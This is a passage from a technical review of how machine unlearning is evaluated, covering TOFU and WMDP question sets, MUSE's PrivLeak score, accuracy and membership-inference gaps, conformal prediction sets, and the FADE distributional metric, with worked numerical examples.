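| Other authors (retain set) | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.658 |

The probability of the omitted facts fell, but hardly more than that of facts about unrelated authors. The drop therefore seems to come from general damage to the model, with very little forgetting of the authors themselves. Someone who tested only the five requested facts per author would have seen a large drop and might have concluded that the model had forgotten the author.

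Whether this counts as a failure depends on the request. A retain-only model trained without the five requested facts would still know the other five, so by that standard the unlearned model is right to keep them. The score is wrong only if it is taken to show that the model no longer holds private information about someone. Kim and colleagues are concerned with this broader claim, because a person who asks for deletion can't see what the model has memorised and is likely to leave things out.

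Requesting that the model unlearn every fact is not a safe way around this. In a second run, the request also included the remaining five facts about each author, which the model had never learned. The learned facts in the request ended at 0.292, about the same as before, but the retain set fell to 0.412 instead of 0.658. GA on answers the model doesn't know removes nothing and disturbs whatever else the same weights encode.

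### Methods that fit the test questions

Developers can also tune their unlearning methods to a fixed set of questions. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 for *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* and found that 82% used separate lists of forget and retain questions. Two benchmarks, TOFU and WMDP, appeared in 31% of the papers. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) consists of multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

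A filter written for TOFU searches the question and the response for the full name of any author in the forget set and, if it finds one, replaces the response with an apology. It blocked every question in the 1% and 5% forget sets and 99.7% in the 10% set, where it missed one because the text contained only a surname. It blocked nothing in the retain set. The model behind the filter was unchanged. The filter wouldn't score well on forget quality, because a fixed apology is nothing like a retain-only model's guesses, but it would score well in a study that counts refusals as forgetting.

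Embedding-Corrupted Prompts (ECO), a published unlearning method, uses a classifier to recognise questions about forgotten topics and then scrambles them before the model processes them. In the first version, the developers trained the WMDP classifier on the benchmark's questions instead of on the documents supplied for unlearning. The evaluation software adds a line to each question that names its topic, and the classifier relied on the word "college", which appeared in the topics of the retain questions but not in those of the forget questions. When Thaker and colleagues removed the added line, the classifier's accuracy fell from perfect to 37%, which is worse than guessing.

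Other methods also handled small changes to the questions badly. Thaker and colleagues asked two TOFU questions in one prompt, one about a forgotten author and one about a retained author. A retrained model invented an answer to the first and got the second right. A model trained to refuse declined to answer either question. ECO also tended to refuse, but in one example it answered both correctly, revealing the forgotten author's name.

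One experiment replaced a wrong answer choice in WMDP's retain questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the forget data. This change should not affect anyone who knows the right answer, and the original model's accuracy generally rose. But the accuracy of the model unlearned with RMU dropped by 28% across general-knowledge subjects, to nearly the level of random guessing, which the ordinary retain questions had not revealed.

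### Adding more references

A benchmark could use 20 paraphrases instead of one. Cho and colleagues concede that more varied answers may help, but they consider any fixed list inadequate because forgotten content can return in many forms.

A longer list would have caught several of these failures. Scoring the original sentence as well as the paraphrase is enough to catch the GA model's failure in their own experiment, and a handful of rephrasings would pick up much of the probability that NPO moves around. Adding plausible wrong answers can also reveal refusals and gibberish, provided the score uses their likelihoods directly and not only a ratio. Cho and colleagues list a retain-only model's ten most likely answers to a question about the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father. Based on their NLLs, these ten answers account for about 72% of the total probability of that model's possible replies,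 but only about two millionths in a model unlearned with direct preference optimisation.

The same numbers also show the limits of a list. For two other retain-only models, which differ only in their random seeds, the ten sentences cover about 55% and 36% of the output, so the list fits one model better than equivalent ones. The list shows that the unlearned model doesn't give these answers, but not what it generates instead. The remaining probability could be on refusals, nonsense or a rephrasing of the true fact that isn't on the list. Finding out requires sampling from the unlearned model.

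Adding reference answers also doesn't supply missing questions. Jia and colleagues argue that a complete set of questions would have to cover everything a model could infer from the forget set, and that writing one is as hard as unlearning itself. Kim and colleagues tried to generate the questions from the model by prompting it to list facts about a person, asking follow-up questions, and discarding answers it didn't repeat consistently. On TOFU, 54% of the resulting questions concerned things the model had never learned, compared with 68% and 91% for two simpler methods. Such questions do less harm in a test than in an unlearning request, but they make the result less informative, because an unlearned model will fail them whether or not it has forgotten anything. Testers can remove them by first asking the original model every question.

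Thaker and colleagues recommend holding some questions back from developers. This would have exposed a classifier fitted to particular questions. It would have exposed the keyword filter only if the hidden questions also didn't give the author's full name, as TOFU's questions usually do.

Testing against several sets of reference answers also makes a model more likely to fail by chance. Suppose a benchmark computes forget quality separately for 20 sets and requires a model to pass every test at the 0.05 threshold. If the tests were independent, a perfectly unlearned model would fail at least one of them 64% of the time. They aren't independent, so the true figure is lower, but some correction is still necessary. The usual correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025. On the 1% set, a model could then pass with a KS gap as large as 0.40, close to the 0.45 gap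 for Maini and colleagues' original model before any unlearning.

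## Average gaps in accuracy and membership inference

Some scores avoid written paraphrases by testing a model on the forget examples themselves. For image classifiers, researchers usually measure how many forget images the unlearned model still labels correctly. For language models, they often measure how easily an attacker can tell that the forget texts were in the training data. In both cases, they average over the forget set and compare the result with a retain-only model's. This takes fairly little compute because it needs only one retain-only model. However, two models can have the same average and still treat individual examples very differently.

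### The accuracy gap

The accuracy gap is the unlearned model's accuracy on the forget set minus the retain-only model's. *SUPREME* (Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues, 2026) keeps the sign, so a positive gap means the unlearned model still classifies too many images correctly. Other papers report only the size of the gap.

The target is often far from zero accuracy. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Fake Forgetting through Uncertainty Quantification*, removed a random 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and retrained a classifier on the rest. It labelled 91.4% of the removed images correctly, almost the same as its 91.8% on test images, because it had learned what a ship looks like from other ships. An unlearned model that got every removed image wrong would be 91 points off. (If the forget set is a whole class, a retain-only model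 has no reason to use that label at all, and its accuracy should be near zero.)

This limits how large the accuracy gap can get on randomly chosen images. One method apparently removed almost nothing, since the classifier still had 99.5% accuracy on both the forget set and the retain set, but its gap was only 8.1 points.

A tiny gap in accuracy doesn't guarantee similar membership inference results either. When Shi and colleagues removed half of the training images, a model unlearned by training on random labels had 89.5% accuracy on those images, against 89.0% for the retain-only model. But a membership attack scored 61% on the unlearned model and 83% on the retain-only one.

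### PrivLeak

Membership inference means guessing from a model's behaviour whether an example was in its training data. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, built such an attack into a benchmark for language models, with BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books as forget sets. They compute Min-K% Prob for each text in the forget set and in a hold-out set, which contains texts that none of the models trained on. They then calculate the AUC, a standard measure of how well a score separates two groups. In MUSE, the AUC is in effect the chance that a random forget text looks less familiar to the model than a random hold-out text. It should be about 0.5 for a retain-only model, which has seen neither. The benchmark's score is

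PrivLeak = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retain-only model) / AUC of retain-only model

usually multiplied by 100, as in *GROM*. A negative value means under-unlearning, where the forget texts still look too familiar. A positive value means over-unlearning, where they look stranger than texts the model has never seen. Many papers on membership inference orient the AUC the other way, with 1 for a fully exposed forget set, and that would reverse the signs.

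The table gives some of the results on news articles. The AUC column is calculated from the PrivLeak scores and the retain-only model's AUC of 0.47. The last column shows how well each model answers questions about the retain set.

| Model | PrivLeak | AUC | Retain-set score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −99.8 | 0.001 | 55.2 |
| Retain-only | 0 | 0.47 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent (GA) | 5.2 | 0.49 | 0.0 |
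| Gradient difference | 108.1 | 0.98 | 27.3 |
| NPO | 24.4 | 0.58 | 0.0 |
| NPO, held close to the original on the retain set | −95.8 | 0.02 | 45.4 |

The unlearned model with the PrivLeak closest to zero is the one that GA destroyed, and its score falls just outside the −5% to 5% band that Lee and colleagues treat as acceptable. That band is a little odd, because a model on which the attack does no better than chance would fail for over-unlearning. With a baseline of 0.47, an AUC of 0.5 gives a PrivLeak of 6.4%.

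The sign of PrivLeak can also mislead. On the Harry Potter books, GA again produced a model that reproduced nothing, answered nothing and had no utility, but its PrivLeak of −25.0 counts as under-unlearning. The forget and hold-out texts may differ in ways unrelated to training, and dividing by the retain-only model's AUC doesn't correct for those differences when the unlearned model is broken. *EvoMU* (2026) also warns that Min-K% Prob can vary a lot with the sample of texts evaluated.

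Over-unlearning is a failure because an attacker can recognise it. Suppose a hospital's model gives unseen patient records an NLL of about 2 per token. A record with an NLL of 0.3 was probably in the training data. A record with an NLL of 9 probably was too, since ordinary training would hardly make one patient's record so improbable. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) separates efficacy, meaning the model no longer holds the example, from privacy, meaning nobody can tell it was ever there. Unlearning that leaves a record with an NLL of 9 may achieve efficacy but does not achieve privacy.

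### Errors that cancel

If some examples are under-unlearned and others over-unlearned, the errors can cancel in the average. In the invented example below, the hold-out texts have NLLs between 2.5 and 3.5 per token under both models, and the attack uses the NLL directly.

| | First half of the forget set | Second half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retain-only model | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Unlearned model | 0.5 | 5.5 | 3.0 |

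The mean gap is zero. PrivLeak is also zero, because the first half always scores as more familiar than the hold-out texts and the second half always scores as less familiar, which makes the AUC ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5. But the unlearned model gives a typical token in the first half a probability of 0.61, compared with 0.05 in the retain-only model, so it has clearly kept those texts. An attacker who flags every text with an NLL below 2.5 or above 3.5 would identify the whole forget set without error.

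Averaging the absolute differences instead would give 2.5 and reveal the problem without new measurements. But even two retain-only models differ on individual texts, so this average is never exactly zero, and judging it properly requires at least a second retain-only model.

Differences in accuracy can cancel out in the same way. An unlearned classifier may still recognise ten unusual photographs that a retain-only model would get wrong, and fail on ten easy ones that the retain-only model would get right.

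### Attacks on individual examples

A weak membership attack can also detect too little. Andreou and colleagues used six methods to remove individual celebrities from two kinds of face classifier. The gap in membership scores stayed within ±0.05 for all twelve combinations, but the accuracy gap on new photographs of the removed people ranged from 0 to 89 points. They say the methods may offer similar privacy, or the attack may be too weak for this dataset. The second explanation seems more likely for a model that still recognises nearly every photograph.

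Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, compare the usual attack, which applies one rule to every example, with an attack that fits a separate rule to each. For a given image, they collect 128 models that trained on it and then unlearned it, and 128 models that never saw it. In each model they take the probability p of the correct label, convert it to log(p/(1 − p)), and fit a normal curve to each group of 128 values. The attack then compares how likely the tested model's value is under each curve.

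Suppose the values for an image average 2.0 in the models that unlearned it and 0.5 in those never trained on it, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups. If the model under test gives 1.6, which corresponds to a probability of 0.83, the attack calculates an 89% chance that the image was in the training data. An attack that applies the same rule to every image would not flag this one, because many images that a classifier was never trained on also get 0.83 or more.

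Hayes and colleagues trained 256 classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10. From each, they unlearned 40 different sets of 200 images, all from the same class, which gave 10,240 unlearned models. Before unlearning, the single-rule and per-example attacks were both right more than 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The strongest methods brought the single-rule attack below 55%, but the per-example attack's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. If the single-rule attack reached 55%, for example, the per-example attack would reach 60% to 65%. The two attacks ranked the methods in a similar order, so the single-rule attack, which takes less compute, may still show which of two methods is better, even though it understates how much both leak.

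The per-example results also show damage that an average hides. Every method made some forget images easier to identify than before unlearning. Gradient difference also made nearly 70% of retain images easier to identify, possibly because its training on the retain set made the model overfit them.

These findings carry over to language models, at least for finetuned data. Hayes and colleagues finetuned Google's PaLM 2 on 1,000 ordinary prompts and responses plus 300 special ones: 100 random strings, 100 with invented personal details and 100 with false answers. They then tried to unlearn each group. When they did this by training further on the retain set, the per-example attack stayed at or above 80% for the personal details and the false answers. The random strings were hardest to identify after two passes of unlearning. By the tenth pass, they were as easy to identify as at the start,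 because the model now assigned them abnormally low probabilities.

Stopping unlearning separately for each example did not solve the problem in another experiment on the random strings. Hayes and colleagues dropped a string from the process once its probability had fallen below its average in models trained without it. The attack still reached over 75%, because unlearning the remaining strings kept lowering the probabilities of the dropped ones.

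### The number of models needed

PrivLeak requires one retain-only model, while the per-example attack requires dozens or hundreds. Hayes and colleagues report 2,400 models for the PaLM 2 experiment, but the procedure they describe yields 160: 20 finetuned without the special examples, 20 finetuned with them, and 120 unlearned versions. The larger figure seems to count pairs of models. Training even 160 was practical only because every model started from the same pretrained PaLM 2 and trained on at most 1,300 examples. The same approach would work for TOFU, but not for text that a model learned in pretraining.

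Using fewer models makes the attack less precise. For PaLM 2, each curve was fitted to ten values instead of 128. If the values are normally distributed, the estimated standard deviation has an error of about 24%, compared with about 6% for 128 values.

The attack also assumes that the values follow a normal distribution, but Hayes and colleagues found an unlearned image whose values did not. A poor fit can make an unlearned model look safer than it is. The attack may also overstate the risk, because it assumes an attacker who knows the training procedure and can obtain similar data, and few real attackers could do both. Hayes and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that privacy is usually judged by the worst case.

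### Conformal prediction sets

Accuracy depends only on a classifier's top label, so it doesn't show when the correct label is a close second. Shi and colleagues check for this with conformal prediction, a method that turns a classifier's probabilities into a set of plausible labels. They take 2,000 images that the model wasn't trained on and compute one minus the probability of the correct label for each. They set the threshold at the value that 95% of these results fall below. For any other image, the set contains every label for which one minus its probability is below the threshold.

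If the threshold is 0.9, every label with a probability above 0.1 enters the set. Suppose the model was meant to forget a photograph of a cat, and now gives it 0.55 for "dog", 0.35 for "cat" and very little for anything else. The photograph counts as forgotten under the accuracy metric, but "cat" is still in the set. Shi and colleagues call this "fake forgetting". Their results for 5,000 removed CIFAR-10 images were as follows.

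| Model | Misclassified images | Correct label still in the set | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retain-only | 431 | 132 | 30.6% |
| Further training on the retain set | 192 | 112 | 58.3% |
| Training on random labels | 380 | 173 | 45.5% |

The retain-only model has never seen these images, so its 30.6% can't be leftover knowledge. It confuses cats with dogs, as any classifier might. When Shi and colleagues removed half of the training data, its share rose to 57.3%, compared with 66.6% and 68.4% for the two unlearned models. They state that they don't accuse the retain-only model of fake forgetting. Only the difference between an unlearned model's share and the retain-only model's share can count as evidence against the unlearned model.

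A model that has forgotten perfectly should keep the correct label in most sets. The threshold is chosen so that the sets include the correct label for about 95% of unseen images, and the retain-only model's sets included it for 94.1% of the forget images. A model that excluded the correct label from nearly every set would have overshot. That may be acceptable for removing a bias or an outdated fact, and for such cases Shi and colleagues use a separate criterion under which less is always better. For privacy, they use the gap to the retain-only model.

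Their main score, the Conformal Ratio, divides the share of sets that contain the correct label by the average number of labels in a set, so errors in the two parts can again cancel. The retain-only model scores 0.941/1.089 = 0.864. The closest method is SalUn, which changes only the weights most relevant to the forget data and scores 0.987/1.132 = 0.872. Gradient difference scores 0.934/1.068 = 0.875, slightly further away, even though both parts of its ratio are closer to the retain-only model's. SalUn's sets contain the correct label too often but are also too large, and the two errors nearly cancel. Reporting the two parts separately would avoid this.

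All of these results concern image classifiers. The method doesn't transfer directly to language models, because a free-text answer has no short list of labels from which to build such a set.

### The choice of forget examples

An average also depends on which examples are in the forget set. *Challenging Forgets* notes that most evaluations have used random forget sets, and MUSE divides its news articles randomly. A random sample consists mainly of ordinary examples, which a retain-only model handles almost as well as if it had trained on them. *When unlearning is free* (2025) reports that examples with little influence on a model can be left out of unlearning without weakening privacy. If so, much of a random forget set may not test unlearning.

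Suppose 1% of a dataset's images are so unusual that a classifier gets them right only if it trained on them. A random forget set of 1,000 images contains about ten. A method that fails to forget those ten but matches the retain-only model on everything else has an accuracy gap of one point, which most papers would count as excellent. On a forget set containing only such images, the same method would have a gap of 100 points.

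*Challenging Forgets* therefore searches for the forget set whose influence is hardest to erase. This gives a better idea of how badly a method can fail, but little information about how it handles a typical request.

Small random sets also add noise. In one test, Andreou and colleagues removed a random 0.1% of the face images, about 18 photographs, so a single photograph changed the accuracy by more than five points. Training on random labels produced an average gap of −49 points over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 34. The runs also differed in starting weights and data order, so the choice of photographs explains only part of that spread.

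A less demanding safeguard is to report accuracy separately on the forget images that the retain-only model gets wrong. In the example with ten unusual images, this would reveal the failure, provided the retain-only model makes few other mistakes. Shi and colleagues' retain-only model got 431 of its 5,000 forget images wrong. An unlearned model that labelled most of those correctly would probably still be relying on having trained on them. A second retain-only model would show how many of the 431 a model can get right without training on them.

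## How FADE compares whole output distributions

FADE (Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence) compares the unlearned model with the retain-only model, without written reference answers. Cho and colleagues have both models answer each question many times, then compute the probability each model assigns to the other's answers. FADE is zero if both models assign the same probability to every possible answer, and it grows as these probabilities diverge.

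Cho and colleagues released FADE in October 2025 and presented it at a NeurIPS workshop that year, so it has had little outside testing. George, Murata and colleagues have since used it in *TILDE* (2026) to evaluate image generators. K-FADE, short for "K-FAC for Distribution Erasure", has a similar name but is an unlearning method. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues introduced it in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) and judge it on TOFU by forget quality and model utility.

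### The formula

Take one question, and let r(x) be the probability that the retain-only model answers it with the text x. Let u(x) be the same probability for the unlearned model. Then

FADE = average of ln(r(x)/u(x)) over the retain-only model's answers + average of ln(u(x)/r(x)) over the unlearned model's answers

A model produces each text in proportion to its probability, so the first average equals the sum of r(x) × ln(r(x)/u(x)) over all possible texts. That sum is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The second average is the KL divergence with the two models swapped. Cho and colleagues note that FADE shares several properties with the KL divergence. FADE is in fact exactly the sum of the two KL divergences, known as the Jeffreys divergence.

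Collecting the terms for each answer gives a more convenient form:

FADE = Σ (r(x) − u(x)) × ln(r(x)/u(x))

If r(x) is larger than u(x), both factors are positive, and if it is smaller, both are negative. Every answer therefore adds zero or a positive amount. An answer the unlearned model gives too often can't offset one it gives too rarely, so errors don't cancel as they can in PrivLeak or an accuracy gap.

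If the first term is 1.8, an answer from the retain-only model is typically e^1.8, or about six, times as likely under that model as under the unlearned one. Three such answers would usually give someone who knew both models odds of about 220 to 1 in favor of the retain-only model. Strict unlearning requires that nobody can tell the models apart, so both terms must be close to zero.

### Missing answers and added answers

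The two terms detect different faults. The term averaged over the retain-only model's answers is large when the unlearned model no longer makes the guesses that a model without the knowledge would make. The term averaged over the unlearned model's answers is large when that model gives answers the retain-only model would not, such as remembered facts, refusals or nonsense.

Suppose a question about someone's job has four possible answers: two wrong jobs (A and B), the true job, and a refusal. The retain-only model gives A with probability 0.50, B with 0.38, the true job with 0.10 (by luck), and the refusal with 0.02.

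One unlearned model almost always answers A and gives each of the other three answers a probability of only e^−100. The retain-only model gives A a probability of 0.50, so the term that averages over the unlearned model's answers is ln(1/0.50), or 0.69. The term that averages over the retain-only model's answers is 49, because half of those answers are almost impossible under the unlearned model.

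Another unlearned model behaves exactly like the retain-only model half the time and otherwise writes a string of nonsense, to which the retain-only model gives a probability of e^−100. It still produces every normal guess at half the usual rate, so the term that averages over the retain-only model's answers is again only ln 2, or 0.69. The term that averages over its own answers is 49. A metric that used only one of these terms would show little difference between one of the two unlearned models and the retain-only model.

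### Scoring a memory and a refusal

The next table compares the same retain-only model with two others. The original model has had no unlearning and can still give the job. The refusing model declines to answer 97% of the time. The last two columns show how much each answer adds to FADE.

| Answer | Retain-only | Original | Refusing | Added for the original | Added for the refusing model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
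| Wrong job A | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1.04 | 1.92 |
| Wrong job B | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.77 | 1.35 |
| True job | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 1.76 | 0.21 |
| Refusal | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 3.69 |
| FADE (before rounding) | | | | 3.57 | 7.16 |

The original model gives the true job nine times out of ten and scores about 3.6. The refusing model gives it once in a hundred attempts, less often than the retain-only model guesses it, and scores about 7.2. As distances, both scores are correct: the refusing model really is easier to distinguish from one that never saw the data. But anyone who read FADE as a measure of remaining knowledge would rank the two models the wrong way round, and would conclude that unlearning had made things worse. (Yoon and colleagues would call such a refusal output control, not unlearning.)

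The true job accounts for about half of the original model's score but only 3% of the refusing model's, a difference that the totals hide. A tester could recover much of this breakdown from a real FADE run by sorting the sampled answers into true answers, plausible wrong ones, refusals and nonsense, then comparing each category's share between the two models. The sorting needs a judge, and judges make mistakes, but it needs no new samples.

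A low score is possible in this example. George and colleagues propose lowering the probability of an image generator's unwanted outputs and dividing the freed probability among its other outputs in proportion to their original probabilities. If a developer did this to the original model and cut the true job from 0.90 to 0.10, the other three answers would rise ninefold, to 0.45, 0.36 and 0.09, and FADE would fall to 0.11. The score is this low because the invented original model already ranked the two wrong jobs almost as the retain-only model does. A real model may have quite different second choices, including the rephrasings of the trained answer that Li and colleagues found.

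### Estimating the score from samples

Nobody can sum over every text a language model might write, so Cho and colleagues estimate the two averages from samples. For each question, they draw 100 answers from each model and compute the probability of all 200 under both models. The 10% forget set has 400 questions, so this takes 40,000 answers from each model. The calculation needs only token probabilities, which are also used to compute an answer's NLL.

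Suppose ten answers from the retain-only model in the example contain job A five times, job B four times and the true job once. The logarithm of the ratio of each job's probability under the retain-only model to its probability under the original model is 2.30 for A, 2.25 for B and −2.20 for the true job. The ten values average 1.83, and the exact value of that term is 1.80.

The model must generate each sample by picking every token at random according to its own probabilities. Cho and colleagues avoid the usual ways of making text more readable, such as top-k sampling, which considers only the k most likely tokens at each step. With these methods, the answers would no longer follow the distribution in the formula. In the extreme case where each model always gives its most likely answer, the retain-only model outputs A, the original outputs the true job, and the estimate is 4.5 instead of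 3.6.

#### Absolute values

Neither term can be negative in theory, but its estimate can be if the sample happens to contain many answers to which the other model assigns a higher probability. Cho and colleagues therefore take the absolute value of each estimate before adding the two, so that a negative estimate doesn't cancel a positive one.

Taking absolute values turns sampling noise into a positive bias. Suppose two models are nearly identical, the true value of each term is 0.005, and the estimate has a standard error of 0.01, which is realistic for 100 samples. The estimate is negative about 31% of the time. Over many repetitions, the signed estimate averages 0.005 but its absolute value averages 0.009, so FADE averages 0.018 instead of 0.010.

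The bias disappears when the models are far apart, because the estimates are then rarely negative. It also shrinks if a tester averages over all the questions before taking absolute values. It matters mostly for near-perfect models, where a tester wants to know whether the remaining distance is real. A tester could avoid the problem by adding u(x)/r(x) − 1 to the log ratio of each answer from the retain-only model, and r(x)/u(x) − 1 to that of each answer from the unlearned model. These additions average zero in theory and prevent any single answer from having a negative value. They can be very noisy when the models are far apart, so this remedy suits only close comparisons.

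#### The baseline

Retain-only models differ from one another by chance, so even successful unlearning should not bring FADE down to zero. Cho and colleagues train retain-only models with three seeds and compute FADE between them. They treat the result as a practical lower limit, and count an unlearned model as equivalent to the retain-only model if its FADE score is at or near that limit.

The FADE paper doesn't define "near". Its baseline uses only three pairs drawn from three models, and each model appears in two of them, so it gives a rough idea of normal variation but not a reliable pass mark. Forget quality has the opposite problem because its threshold is precise but the quantity it applies to is hard to interpret.

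Cho and colleagues also suggest computing FADE on the retain set, to check that unlearning has not damaged the rest of the model. McKinney and colleagues use a KL divergence for much the same purpose, but they measure it from the original model, on ordinary instructions unrelated to the forget set. A small value means that unlearning has changed the model's outputs little, which is the goal on these instructions but would be a failure on the forget set.

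### Results on TOFU

For their main experiment, Cho and colleagues started from LLaMA3.1-8B finetuned on all of TOFU and tried to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of that data with GA, GD, NPO, DPO and IHL (the inverted hinge loss). They ran each method for five epochs (passes through the data) with three random seeds. They also trained a separate retain-only model for each forget set and tracked FADE and forget quality across epochs.

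All five methods used LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices to add to them. The main results are for matrices of rank 32, and Cho and colleagues repeated the tests with ranks 4, 8 and 16.

No method brought FADE close to the baseline on any forget set. With DPO and NPO, FADE often levelled off far above the baseline. With GA and GD, it rose as unlearning went on, so by this measure both methods were worse than no unlearning.

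These results contradict forget quality, which improved greatly on the 1% set and made IHL look almost perfect on the 10% set. Cho and colleagues conclude that existing unlearning objectives push a model in the wrong direction. This is easy to believe for GA, because its objective rewards making the true answer unlikely without specifying what should replace it.

The conclusion is less certain for unlearning in general. All five methods used the same learning rate, ten times the rate used to teach the model the facts, and gentler settings for each method might have done less damage. The comparison also omits AltPO, the obvious method to test next because its plausible invented answers are much closer to what FADE rewards.

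The estimates appear stable. With 100 samples per question, Cho and colleagues report little variation between runs, except for models that had moved far from the retain-only model. The baseline hardly varied. They attribute this to the narrow range of guesses a TOFU question leaves a model that doesn't know the author.

### One question in detail

The retain-only model's ten most likely answers to the question about the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father show where such scores come from. The table gives four of them, with the NLL of each under that model (A) and under the two retain-only models with other seeds (B and C). Probabilities are in brackets.

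| Answer | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| a professional videographer | 1.2 (30%) | 2.8 (6%) | 6.4 (0.2%) |
| a respected dermatologist in Taipei | 1.9 (15%) | 0.9 (41%) | 1.7 (18%) |
| a dietitian | 3.4 (3%) | 7.2 (0.07%) | 10.6 (0.002%) |
| a respected dermatologist in Taiwan | 3.9 (2%) | 5.1 (0.6%) | 2.0 (14%) |

Cho and colleagues take the full list as evidence that retain-only models converge on similar answers. All three models do assign a high probability to the dermatologist in Taipei, although none was trained on any text about the family. They also agree when asked for the full name of a writer born in Baku. Two sentences with the invented name Zeynab Nazirova make up roughly 37%, 12% and 31% of the three models' answers.

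But the models agree only loosely. Model A's most likely answer, the videographer, is almost absent from model C's output, and A is over 1,300 times as likely as C to give dietitian as an answer. Since every answer adds a non-negative amount to FADE, the ten listed answers give a lower limit for the score on this question. That limit is about 1.0 between A and B, 2.8 between A and C, and 1.0 between B and C. In the invented example, a model that retained everything scored 3.6. A tester who had FADE for this question alone could easily mistake a harmless change of seed for leftover knowledge. Averaging over hundreds of questions keeps the baseline stable, but it doesn't make the scores on individual questions more reliable.

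The unlearned models are much further away. In the next table, the middle column shows how much the same ten answers add to FADE when the comparison is with the model named on the left. The right-hand column covers the opposite direction, giving the log ratio ln(u/r) for outputs that Cho and colleagues list for each unlearned model. This ratio is the output's NLL under the retain-only model minus its NLL under the model that generated it.

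| Model compared with A | Added by A's ten answers | Log ratio of the model's own outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Retain-only B | 1.0 | |
| Retain-only C | 2.8 | |
| DPO | 11 | 62 (refusal), 33 and 34 (a job) |
| NPO | 17 | 188 to 204 (gibberish) |
| IHL | 132 | 69 ("the" over and over) |
| GD | 1,110 | −5 ("and" over and over), 52 ("narratives" over and over) |
| GA | 1,360 | 52 ("narratives" over and over) |

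The NPO model gives the normal guesses a very low but not extreme probability, and its main fault is in the text it generates. The GD model shows the reverse pattern. One of its two outputs, an endless repetition of "and", is slightly more likely under the retain-only model than under the GD model itself, so the damage is visible only in the normal guesses that the GD model fails to produce.

Cho and colleagues sort these results into two failure modes, nonsense (GA, GD, IHL and NPO) and refusal (DPO), and report the same pattern for other questions. NPO's nonsensical outputs start fluently but never make a point, such as a remark about the role of a hairdresser.

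The DPO results have a third fault, which neither label covers. Two of the three DPO outputs listed say that the father is a civil engineer, which is the true answer in the TOFU dataset. The exact sentence the model learned is only about ten times less likely than the refusal. FADE doesn't separate the remembered fact from the refusal, because the retain-only model would rarely give either. Reading a few of the sampled answers is enough to find the remembered fact.

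Some of the NLLs reported for the sampled outputs look too high. Cho and colleagues report that the GA model gave the same output in all 100 trials, which would be expected only if that output had a probability close to one. Its listed NLL of 100.5 corresponds to a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The retain-only model's NLL is 45.8 for a plain sentence about a civil engineer, but only 4.1 for "an accountant". The scoring may have included extra tokens after the end of the answer, such as an end marker that a model stuck in a loop would never produce. Correcting this would change the size of the reported distances, but all the methods would still do poorly because their outputs are plainly unlike those of a retain-only model.

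### What the size of the score depends on

FADE has no upper limit, and much of its range covers differences that a user wouldn't notice. If the refusing model in the example refused 99.7% of the time instead of 97%, with the rest divided equally among the three jobs, its score would rise from 7.2 to 9.6. At 99.97%, it would be 11.9. On the question about the father, GA's ten answers add ten times as much to the score as IHL's do, but calling GA ten times worse would be pointless because both models are useless there.

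Longer answers also produce larger scores. Unlike the truth ratio, FADE does not normalise an answer's probability by its length, so each further token can add to the distance. The GA model assigns an NLL of 1,888 to a short sentence containing the name Zeynab Nazirova, and 4,016 to one that also repeats the details of the question. If two models differ by half a unit per token, the distance is 10 for an answer of 20 tokens and 100 for one of 200. A model that writes long answers can therefore score much worse than one that stops early, and the result may depend on where the tester cuts off the output. Scores from benchmarks with answers of different lengths are not comparable.

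Conversely, an average can hide a small amount of remaining knowledge. Suppose an unlearned model differs from the retain-only model by 1.0 on 39 of the 40 questions in the 1% set, about as much as a retain-only model trained with another seed might. On the last question it behaves like the original model and scores 3.6. Its average is 1.06, which few people would see as a failure, although the model still answers that last question correctly nine times out of ten. Listing the score for each question, beside the scores between retain-only models, would give a tester a chance to notice.

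Rare leaks count for even less. A model might state a person's phone number in 1% of its answers and otherwise match a retain-only model, which would produce that number once in ten billion attempts. The leak would add only about 0.18 to the exact score for that question, and 100 samples would have a 37% chance of containing no leak. For a privacy request, this could be the most serious fault in the model, yet the refusing model, which reveals almost nothing, scores about 40 times as high.

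### Fixed questions and later attacks

FADE samples answers instead of using fixed ones as earlier metrics do, but its questions are still fixed. Distributional equivalence requires the two models to match on every prompt, whereas Cho and colleagues sample answers to the questions in the forget set. A model could match a retain-only model on those questions and still reveal a fact when asked about it differently. Thaker and colleagues showed that some unlearning methods closely fit a benchmark's wording, and sampling more answers to the same question wouldn't expose that. A tester can also compute FADE on rephrased or indirect questions if those questions are written first.

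FADE also requires the probabilities that both models assign to a given text. An outside auditor who can only query a deployed model and read its replies can't calculate the score, even with a retain-only model. The auditor could still compare samples of the two models' replies, but would need another way to measure the difference.

Cho and colleagues hope that FADE will lead to unlearning that is harder to undo. They cite earlier studies in which forgotten material returned after simple interventions, such as further training or storing the model's weights with fewer digits. They hypothesise that developers have been optimising for metrics that reward hiding knowledge, and that methods with a low FADE would resist these attacks better. The idea is reasonable, but their main experiments don't test it, because they don't attack any of the unlearned models. They also had no low-FADE model to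 test, since none of the five methods reached the baseline.

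## Classifier scores and output distributions in image generators

Cho and colleagues also applied FADE to text-to-image diffusion models. Such a model learns to estimate the random noise added to a captioned image, given the noisy image and the caption. To generate a picture from a prompt, it starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step. Stable Diffusion, the generator in the experiments below, works on a compressed version of the image to save computation.

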